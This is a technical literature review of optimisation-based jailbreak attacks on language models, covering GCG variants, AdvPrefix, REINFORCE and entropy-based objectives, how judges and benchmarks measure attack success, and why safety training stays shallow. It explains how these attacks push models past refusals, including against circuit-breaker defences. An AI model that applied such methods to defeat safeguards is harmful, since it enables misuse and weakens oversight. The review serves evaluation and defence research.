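The extra terms add almost no running time, because the model has already computed the probabilities they use. The average run on Llama-2-7B took 60.9 hours instead of 60.4. Zhou and colleagues also added the loss to AutoDAN, a method that searches for more readable suffixes. AutoDAN failed to jailbreak the Llama model with or without the new loss, so the better objective did not make up for its weak search.

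These comparisons change two things at once, the weights and the refusal penalty. To separate them, Zhou and colleagues varied α, including α = 0, which leaves only the cosine weights. They report that DSN beat GCG at every setting on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, for both models they tried. Reweighting alone therefore seems to account for part of the gain. They plot the results but don't divide the gain between the two changes, so it's unclear how much the refusal penalty adds.

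### Penalising what follows the opening

Xu and colleagues designed the loss in TAO-Attack for models that agree and then refuse. It has two stages. In the first, the search minimises

−log p(t | x) + α · log p(r | x, t)

where r is a refusal that the model might write after the opening t. The attacker collects refusals in advance by sending the request with random suffixes. Xu and colleagues use three, and penalise one at a time until the loss stops falling. A longer list was worse. With seven refusals, the success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 100% to 90%, and the average number of steps rose from 243 to 360.

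Once the model writes the target opening, the search switches to

−log p(t | x) + β · log p(c | x, t)

where c is the continuation that the model has just written, up to 50 words. This stage assumes that c is not a real answer and that something else would be better. It needs no example of a good answer, but it also gives no direction towards one, and the model could avoid the penalty by rewording the same evasion. If refusals reappear in three consecutive steps, the search returns to the first stage.

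Xu and colleagues compared TAO-Attack with I-GCG, a GCG variant whose target response also states that the model's output is harmful. When both attacks started from the same suffix, TAO-Attack had a success rate of 92% on Llama-2-7B and 100% on Mistral-7B, compared with 68% and 80% for I-GCG. TAO-Attack also needed fewer steps on Llama-2-7B (305 instead of 604), but each step took longer, at 6.1 seconds in the first stage and 7.1 in the second, compared with 5.7 for I-GCG.

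Some of this improvement comes from TAO-Attack's way of ranking token swaps. The ablation on Llama-2-7B shows the effect of each part:

| Token ranking | Target admits harm | Penalties | Success | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | yes | none | 55% | 702 |
| TAO | yes | none | 65% | 620 |
| TAO | no | refusals | 100% | 261 |
| TAO | no | refusals and continuations | 100% | 243 |
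| TAO | yes | refusals and continuations | 65% | 716 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in success from 65% to 100% to the refusal penalty, but the target changed at the same time. When they restored the admission of harm to the target and kept both penalties, success fell to 65%, the same as with no penalties. The ablation has no run without both the admission and the penalties, so the rise may be largely due to the easier target. The continuation penalty reduced the average number of steps by only 18, and the slower steps in the second stage may have offset that reduction.

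### Is a response without a refusal an answer?

Zhou and colleagues are probably right that refusals are easier to describe than answers, but a model can fail to answer in many ways besides refusing. In the table of GCG's results, outright refusals make up 72% of Llama-2's responses but only 4% of Gemma-2's. If every refusal became an answer and nothing else changed, success would rise from 13% to 85% on Llama-2 but only from 11% to 15% on Gemma-2.

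Zhu and colleagues found an even clearer case when they used GCG to optimise the entire prompt instead of a suffix. Gemma-2 then refused outright less than 1% of the time, but it answered only 7% of the time, and 82% of its responses were unfaithful. Judged by refusals alone, the attack would have seemed almost completely successful.

Lists of refusal phrases also miss some refusals. One of the two most likely first tokens that Yin and colleagues found in Llama-2 was a line break, which no list of apologetic phrases would include. Collecting refusals from the model, as Xu and colleagues do, covers its habits better, but a model under attack may refuse in words that it didn't use before. (Another attack, IRIS, avoids word lists by weakening the internal signal behind refusal.)

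The same lists penalise some real answers. DSN's list includes the word "unethical", which can appear in a warning after a full answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the target opening contains a listed phrase, so the two parts of the loss would work against each other. In some successful attacks in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, the model refused in its first sentences and then answered.

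### Choosing the opening for each model

Zhu and colleagues kept the affirmative objective but changed the target. Their method, AdvPrefix, selects one or more openings for each combination of model and request, and minimises

−log Σₜ p(t | x)

where the sum runs over the selected openings. The search can succeed by making any of them likely, so it need not raise all of them.

The candidates come from the responses of models without safety training, cut off at different lengths. AdvPrefix gives each candidate the score

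20 · log q(t) + log p(t | x₀)

Here q(t) is the share of successful responses when the attacker prefills t, and x₀ is the prompt before optimisation. The first term favours openings that lead to real answers, and the second favours openings the model is already fairly likely to write. These terms often conflict, because longer openings tend to lead to more answers but are less likely. With a weight of 20, doubling q(t) makes up for a probability about a million times lower. The method assumes that results from prefilling with an ordinary prompt predict how the model will respond to an optimised one. Zhu and colleagues found that the two success rates were correlated.

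With a 20-token suffix and four openings per request, the success rate rose from 13% to 26% on Llama-2, from 13% to 54% on Llama-3, from 17% to 60% on Llama-3.1 and from 11% to 40% on Gemma-2. Incomplete responses almost disappeared. On Gemma-2, outright refusals increased from 4% to 16%, but the success rate still rose because far fewer responses were unfaithful. The increase in refusals would have counted as a worse result under an objective focused on refusal.

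Longer suffixes now helped too. With a single selected opening, lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens raised success on Llama-3 from 55% to 70%, and optimising the entire prompt raised it to 80%. With the standard opening, GCG reached only 14% when it optimised the entire prompt.

The main burden comes before the search, when the attacker estimates q(t) by generating and judging 25 responses for every candidate opening. The attacker has to repeat this for each model and request, but can save and reuse the selected openings. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select openings and to measure success, which could inflate the results, but the gains were similar under three other judges when GCG optimised the entire prompt.

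### Optimising the judge's score

A more direct approach is to make the model's own responses the objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* uses a judge that gives each response y a score R(y) between 0 and 1, and maximises the expected score:

E[R(y)], where y is a response drawn from p(y | x)

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities that a response is harmful, this is the probability that the model gives a harmful response, however that response begins.

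Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the attack estimates the gradient from a few, using REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For K responses, the estimate is

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − average score of the other responses) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Suppose the attack has four responses, an answer with a score of 1 and three refusals with scores of 0. The answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each refusal gets 0 − ⅓ = −⅓, so the attack makes the answer more likely and the refusals less likely. It would also make jokes or changes of subject less likely if they scored 0, and it needs no list of phrases. When all four scores are equal, these weights are zero, so the method adds a small constant. The attack then makes the responses less likely if all are harmless and more likely if all are harmful.

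GCG's usual objective is the special case in which the only response is the affirmative opening and its score is always 1. Random sampling alone would work badly at first, because a model with safety training rarely produces anything with a high score. The attack therefore uses up to four responses: the affirmative opening, a random response, the response from greedy decoding, and the most likely harmful response found so far. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate with only the affirmative opening was 35%. It was 34% after adding the random response and extending the opening to a longer text. Including the earlier harmful response raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it further to 73%.

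The researchers changed the objective in both GCG and projected gradient descent, and tested each attack on 200 requests:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judged responses | Projected gradient descent, fixed opening | Projected gradient descent, judged responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
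| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence meant to stop a harmful response while the model is writing it. GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the standard opening and 14% with openings from AdvPrefix. The new objective reached 23% with the standard opening and 50% when it started from harmful responses the undefended model had given, though the 50% figure covers only requests for which such a response existed.

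In GCG, the new objective mattered most for choosing among candidates that the model had already scored. Even with random token swaps in place of GCG's gradient-based shortlist, selecting candidates by the new objective beat standard GCG by a wide margin. Selecting by the new objective also worked well in combination with the gradient of the ordinary affirmative loss.

In one run on Llama 3, a random response became harmful at step 7 and the greedy response at step 17. The probability of the affirmative opening rose until then and fell afterwards, while random responses became more harmful. The opening helped the search find its first success, after which the search made other answers more likely.

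Each step takes more computation than in standard GCG because the attack has to generate responses of up to 128 tokens, have the judge score them, and compare 512 candidate inputs on several long texts instead of one short opening. It still outperformed standard GCG on Llama 3 for most running times. The judge also takes up memory, so for projected gradient descent the researchers used a smaller judge and attacked 17 requests in parallel, compared with 30 to 50 in the original method.

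The judge's accuracy limits the attack, which may find responses that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. With GCG, the same judge guided the search and measured the final success rate, so its mistakes could inflate the result. With projected gradient descent, one model guided the search and another measured success. The success rate still rose on all five models, though by only five points on Llama 2.

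## How is a successful jailbreak counted?

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge can be a check against a list of phrases, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. Reported rates for the same attack on the same model differ widely. For GCG on Llama-2-7B, they range from 13% in the AdvPrefix experiments to 56% in the original GCG experiments by Zou and colleagues.

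Those tests used different requests and different judges. Success rates also depend on how many responses the attacker may draw for each request, how much compute the search uses, and how the experimenter sets up the model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) standardised system prompts and decoding settings because changing them can alter the results a lot.

### Phrase lists, classifiers and language models

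The judge that needs the least compute searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Zhou and colleagues collected its typical mistakes, which include false positives when the model keeps repeating the target opening, or agrees and then changes the subject. Errors also depend on how much of the response the judge checks. If it checks only the first 32 tokens, it can miss a later refusal. If it checks 512, it can count a warning after a full answer as a refusal, which is a false negative.

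A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled responses. The best known, based on Llama-2-13B, comes with the benchmark HarmBench. A general chat model can also judge responses if given written instructions. Zhou and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand to compare such judges with their own ensemble. The ensemble takes a majority vote among GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier and a small model that checks for contradictions between the request and the response and within the response. Chao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on another 300 responses that three experts had labelled.

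| Judge | Accuracy, Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy, Chao and colleagues | False-positive rate, Chao and colleagues | False-negative rate, Chao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase matching | 74% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 60% | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80% | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
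| Ensemble | 82% | – | – | – |

The ensemble's lead of two points is at most six responses, so it is weak evidence that voting helps. Phrase matching did much worse in the second comparison, probably because of the mix of responses. Chao and colleagues included 100 examples from a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and phrase matching counts any ordinary answer as a successful jailbreak. The error rates they report imply that about 110 of the 300 responses were harmful and that phrase matching flagged about 222 as jailbreaks.

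Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people score 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching overrated the responses by 0.48, while the HarmBench classifier overrated them by only 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highest tended to be the less harmful ones.

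They suspected that many jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to. To test this, they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that removed the most refusals from other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. Souly and colleagues therefore have a language model rate how specific and how convincing each response is, rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compute

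score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with ratings of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.625, and both a refusal and fluent nonsense score 0.

Language-model judges vary widely in how many harmful responses they catch. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 responses. It reports precision, the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful, and recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. A trained classifier had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97. Three language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The low error rates of GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B in the table therefore may not apply to other models or instructions.

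*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is even more pessimistic. It tests four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, against human labels for responses to five attacks, and finds that on average they do only slightly better than chance. However, to save labelling effort, the researchers kept only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Still, an attack's success rate depends on how judges label the suspicious responses that remain. On some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which is another reason to doubt ensembles.

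Human labelling standards also differ between studies. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Souly and colleagues judged responses by how useful they would be to an attacker. A confident but wrong answer could therefore be a success in the first study and close to a failure in the second.

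### When judge errors change a comparison

If a judge made the same errors everywhere, it might still rank attacks correctly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why this can't be taken for granted. For one response per request, the expected success rate is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose α is 50% for two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If it flags 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the first model, it reports 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% on the second, it reports 46%. The first model looks less safe only because of the judge. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of declining that two judges often mistook for compliance.

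In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the results with three judges. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate of the eight under phrase matching, 96%, but the lowest, 2.7%, under a language-model judge that used Souly and colleagues' instructions. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses to this attack only translated the request back into English. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 34% with phrase matching, 4% with a trained classifier and 18% with the language-model judge. No judge was always the strictest. For one attack based on nested fiction, the success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37% with the language-model judge.

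An attack that draws many responses gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and an attack draws fifty harmless responses to each request, the judge will flag at least one for 64% of requests, assuming independent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example with Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request's characters and samples up to 10,000 responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

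### Which requests

Five public sets of requests appear often in this literature. The last column gives the sampling error for a true success rate of 50%, calculated with the formula Souly and colleagues used to choose the size of their set.

| Benchmark | Year | Harmful requests | Purpose | Margin at 90% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Testing GCG | ±3.6 points |
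| HarmBench | 2024 | 400 | Comparing attacks and defences by type of harm | ±4.1 points |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | Reproducible tests with a public leaderboard | ±8.2 points |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | Scoring how useful answers are | ±4.6 points |
| ClearHarm | 2025 | 179 | Requests that no public chat model should answer | ±6.1 points |

AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, is repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its requests ask for instructions for the same kind of weapon, so its real margin of error is wider than the table suggests. Many researchers use a subset of 50 requests without near-duplicates, which has a margin of error of about 12 points.

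HarmBench sorts its requests into categories, but responses to many of the requests are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends 41 of the 100 it sampled, on which average judge accuracy was 70%. HarmBench also gives at least one request an affirmative target that belongs to a different request, which misdirects attacks like GCG. JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, avoids duplicates and impossible tasks, and pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much. Its main weakness is that it is small.

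For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This makes answers easy to check, but the set therefore measures little about dangerous expertise. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) object that many requests in older sets are ambiguous or have legitimate uses. Deleting one word from one StrongREJECT request leaves an acceptable programming question whose answer would help the attacker almost as much. An attack that rephrases requests can therefore look effective without overcoming any safety training.

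ClearHarm is a set of requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons that are useful only for causing harm. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the requests, and report that many jailbreaks that work on older sets are much less effective on this one. The set is narrow, and only an expert could tell whether some of the answers are correct.

In 2026, AdvBench is mainly useful for comparison with earlier work. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are still useful for comparing attacks on fixed open-weight models, if someone checks the judge. StrongREJECT's scoring method is probably still more useful than its questions. ClearHarm is the most relevant to severe misuse. The four older benchmarks have been public for more than two years, so developers may have trained newer models on them, and a low success rate could partly reflect that training.

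### GCG on newer models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, varied the model, the requests and the judge together. They attacked three open-weight models with requests from AdvBench and requests for harmful code, and ran each attack ten times.

| Requests | Judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
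| AdvBench | phrase matching | 93.3% | 68.7% | – |
| AdvBench | GPT-4o | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Code | phrase matching | 92.7% | 80.6% | – |
| Code | GPT-4o | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

Phrase matching gave success rates 17 to 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did. It was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because the model's reasoning rarely contains the usual refusal phrases. When Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that chooses tokens and suffixes more randomly, whether the success rate rose also depended on the judge. On Llama-3.2-1B with AdvBench, the rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when judged by phrase matching but fell from 39.9% to 37.8% when judged by GPT-4o.

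They conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models come from different developers and had different safety training, so size may not be the reason. The search was also limited to 20,000 swaps (200 steps with 100 candidates each), about 8% of the number in Zou and colleagues' standard run. A longer search might have raised the 4% for GPT-OSS-20B considerably.

For code requests, the success rate judged by GPT-4o rose clearly on Llama-3.2-1B, by 23 points. On Qwen, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in code. The choice of judge may also have contributed to the increase, since GPT-4o both wrote the code requests and judged the answers.

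### Repeated tries

A model that samples its responses can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 5% and K = 8, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Repeated responses to a fixed prompt are independent, but p usually differs between requests. Some requests fail every time, so failures are correlated across a test set. The table shows four ways to get an average success rate of 5% per try.

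| Chance of success per try | At least one success in eight tries |
| --- | --- |
| 5% for every request | 34% |
| 10% for half of the requests, 0 for the rest | 28% |
| 50% for a tenth of the requests, 0 for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for a twentieth of the requests, 0 for the rest | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they raised the sampling temperature of Llama 2. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, so the success rate over 49 tries rose. They criticise an earlier study for comparing GCG's 31% success rate, measured with one response per request, to the 89% of an attack that took the best of 392. If every response had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

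Even unmodified requests can reach high success rates when many responses are sampled. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 such requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under every judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% with phrase matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language model. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of the increase came from incoherent text that the judges wrongly counted as successful, but much of it seems to be real.

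### Sampling instead of optimising

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) combines optimised prompts with repeated sampling. GCG normally uses nearly all its compute to optimise the suffix, then generates one greedy response. If a suffix has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, that response may well be a refusal. The test then records a failure, even though one user in ten would get the harmful answer, and such rare answers matter when a model is widely used.

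The attacks targeted four models on 100 HarmBench requests. The last column shows the success rate that 50 tries would give if every request had the same chance of success.

| Model | GCG, one response | GCG, 50 responses | Prediction with equal chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | over 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | over 99% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 78% |
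| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 6% | 37% | 95% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how strongly failures cluster on particular requests. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one response but less safe with 50.

One GCG step uses about as much compute as sampling 90 responses of 256 tokens. Beyer and colleagues therefore studied how an attacker should divide a fixed compute budget between optimising the prompt and sampling responses. Matching the harm from the usual single response took the least compute when the attacker optimised much less and sampled 100 to 200 responses. For more harmful results, the best number of samples was near 500, the most they tried. Across attacks, sampling cut the compute needed for the same result by up to a factor of 100, or raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute. Whether the attacker sampled throughout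 the search or only at the end made little difference.

They also checked 400 of the judge's positive verdicts by hand. Its precision was 59% for single greedy responses and 54% where it had flagged only one of many samples. They estimate that correcting for this lowers GCG's 50-response rate on Llama 3.1 only from 65% to 62%, because most successful requests had several flagged responses. But they seem to assume that the judge's errors are independent, and a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may misclassify similar ones.

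Sampling works well partly because optimisation helps less than its success rates suggest. As GCG ran, refusals became rarer, but on three of the four models the share of harmful answers among responses that weren't refusals hardly changed. The same was true when the attack optimised a judge's score, which should have rewarded harmful content directly. Beyer and colleagues can't explain this.

An attacker who plans to sample doesn't need to make any particular response likely. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that makes the first token as unpredictable as possible, by maximising its entropy:

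H = −Σᵢ p(i) · log p(i)

The sum covers a set of allowed tokens, which excludes control tokens. In the earlier four-token example, "Sure" had a probability of 0.6%, so eight samples would include it about 5% of the time. If all four tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be at its maximum and eight samples would include "Sure" 90% of the time. The loss doesn't need a target sequence or a list of refusals.

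After five GCG steps on Llama 3.1, the entropy loss reached a 64% success rate over 50 responses, compared with 46% for the usual affirmative target. After 250 steps, the rates were 84% and 79%. With only one response, the entropy loss did worse, at 29% compared with 37%. It also did worse on the model with circuit breakers, even with 50 responses. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for the entropy loss because it makes every token more random, and the text soon becomes incoherent.

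### What two comparable rates have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues give overlapping advice on reporting. For readers to compare two success rates, each report has to state:

- the exact requests, how the researchers chose them, and how often the model answers them without an attack
- what counts as success, and the judge's version, instructions and threshold
- the judge's precision and recall against human labels, for each model and attack
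- the number of responses per request, the rule for choosing among them, and when the search stops
- the compute for the search, including any other models it uses
- the system prompt, chat template, temperature and maximum response length
- how much the rate varies when the researchers repeat the whole experiment

Giving two attacks the same number of responses is not enough to make a comparison fair. Nguyen and colleagues compared the nested-fiction attack, which had one try, with an attack that rewrites the request in five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. They then allowed each attack at most five responses, which left rewriting with a single search, and its success rate was 16%, against 66% for nested fiction. The limit removed four of rewriting's starting points as well as most of its tries, so neither result shows which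 attack is better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, and running the unmodified requests with the same number of tries, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of asking again.

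## Why do the first few tokens decide so much after safety training?

GCG targets only the opening of a response, yet on some models a full answer often follows. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, enough to start a refusal. In this pattern, which they call shallow safety alignment, the probabilities of later tokens stay close to those of the base model, the pretrained model that developers start from. A model trained this way refuses harmful requests in ordinary use, but may continue a harmful answer if something makes it begin one.

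### Where training changes the probabilities

Refusals start in very few ways. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test the effect of these words alone, Qi and colleagues had the base versions of both models, which have no safety training, continue from a refusal opening. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

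| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what was asked, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. So safety training can make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal.

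To check whether real training does more than that, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σᵢ p_chat(i) · log( p_chat(i) / p_base(i) )

D measures how much training changes the model's probabilities for the next token. If training changes nothing, D is 0. If only two tokens are possible, and training raises the probability of the refusal token from 5% to 95%, D is 2.65. When the models before and after training were given the same harmful answers, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones for both Llama and Gemma.

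Qi and colleagues also started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate rose from near zero to 42% with five tokens, 52% with ten and 57% with forty. Prefilling only an agreeing phrase was far less effective in the AdvPrefix experiments, because a model can switch to a refusal much more easily after agreeing than after starting the answer itself.

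Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the first few tokens matter. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate on harmful instructions rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. They then fine-tuned on the harmful examples with a loss that strongly discourages changes at the first five positions and weakly discourages them at later ones. After full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss.

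### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because human writers don't naturally produce responses that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own responses, and once it consistently starts with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening that training could penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. If a base model assigns "I" a probability of 2% as the first word, the gradient is 0.98. After "I cannot fulfill your", it may assign "request" 98%, which leaves a gradient of 0.02. Training on refusals therefore teaches the model little beyond the opening,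 since the base model can already finish the sentence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early positions, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction.

### Training a model to recover

If shallowness is the problem, training on later positions should help. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. For a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, the loss is

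−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)

Each safety example starts with the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Half of the time k is 0, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above 0, the text can jump mid-sentence from the answer to "I cannot", which no human writer would produce. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier responses.

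| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, Qi and colleagues' instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings, Qi and colleagues' instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence at later tokens rose. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed, and the win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. GCG remained much more successful than prefilling, which suggests that a suffix does more than get the model past its first few tokens. The retrained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks may defeat the method.

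Other training methods also affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. The staged method also made models more resistant to prefilling. Standard training still had some effect at these positions, so its shallowness is a matter of degree.

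A model may also still detect harm late in a response, where it no longer refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that opens the assistant's turn and inserts it partway through a harmful response. The model's internal state at the marker distinguishes harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at ordinary response tokens, and the distinction becomes clearer the further the response has gone. Safety training seems to have tied the detection of harm to the place where a response normally starts.

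The account also assumes that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in the positions of a response over several rounds. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracks the first 16 positions in one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. A refusal token was the leading candidate at some point in 98% of the unsafe responses and in all the safe ones. The difference was that in safe responses, the refusal tokens stayed likely until the model settled on them.

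### Measuring the logit gap

In *Logit-Gap Steering* (accepted at NeurIPS 2026), Li and Liu (2025) measured how much training changes the first token. They gave base and chat versions of three small models the same 520 AdvBench requests in the same chat template. For each request, they computed the logit gap between the highest-scoring entry on a list of about two dozen refusal words and phrases and the highest-scoring entry on a list of eight affirmative words. The last column is the exponential of the chat model's median gap.

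| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, chat | Refusal token likelier than affirmative token by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 330,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | 2.7 million |

Training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of requests, depending on the model. With greedy decoding, the chat models' first token was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of requests. Most of the other responses began with a longer preamble, such as "I'm sorry, but".

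The size of the gap depends heavily on the word lists. The refusal list includes ordinary words such as "not" and "However". When Li and Liu cut both lists to three words, Llama's average gap fell from 12.7 to −0.3 and was positive on only 52% of requests. Adding synonyms to the original lists changed nothing, because the words with the highest logits were already on them. They conclude that the gap is useful for comparing requests or inputs within one model, but not for comparing models with different vocabularies.

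### Closing the gap

Li and Liu then searched for suffixes that close the gap. Their method uses no gradients. It shortlists tokens that the model already considers plausible, estimates from forward passes how much each would reduce the gap, and adds the best ones until

predicted reduction from token 1 + … + predicted reduction from token k ≥ initial gap

The score behind these predictions combines the estimated fall in the gap with the fall in the refusal logit relative to a neutral word and the rise in the affirmative logit. Over the full vocabulary, it explained only 17% to 47% of the variation in how much tokens changed the gap. Within the shortlist, it ranked tokens well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.82. But adding up the predictions assumes that each token has the same effect wherever it appears in the suffix. When Li and Liu compared the initial scores with how much each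 token reduced the gap in context, the correlation was 0.60 on Gemma, 0.42 on Llama and only 0.11 on Qwen.

Li and Liu used two versions of the search, one of which builds on whole phrases, to find eight suffixes for each model family. They added "Here's" to the end of every suffix and tested the suffixes on 13 models, most of them larger than the models used in the search. A response counted as a success if a language-model judge classified it as compliant and on topic. The averages below are across all 13 models on AdvBench.

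| Text added to the request | Average success | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Here's" alone | 26% | 4–58% |
| "Sure, here's" alone | 35% | 5–69% |
| GCG suffix and "Sure, here's" | 35% | 3–66% |
| Token-based suffix and "Here's" | 30% | 4–69% |
| Phrase-based suffix and "Here's" | 42% | 14–68% |
| Any of the eight suffixes | 77% | 38–95% |

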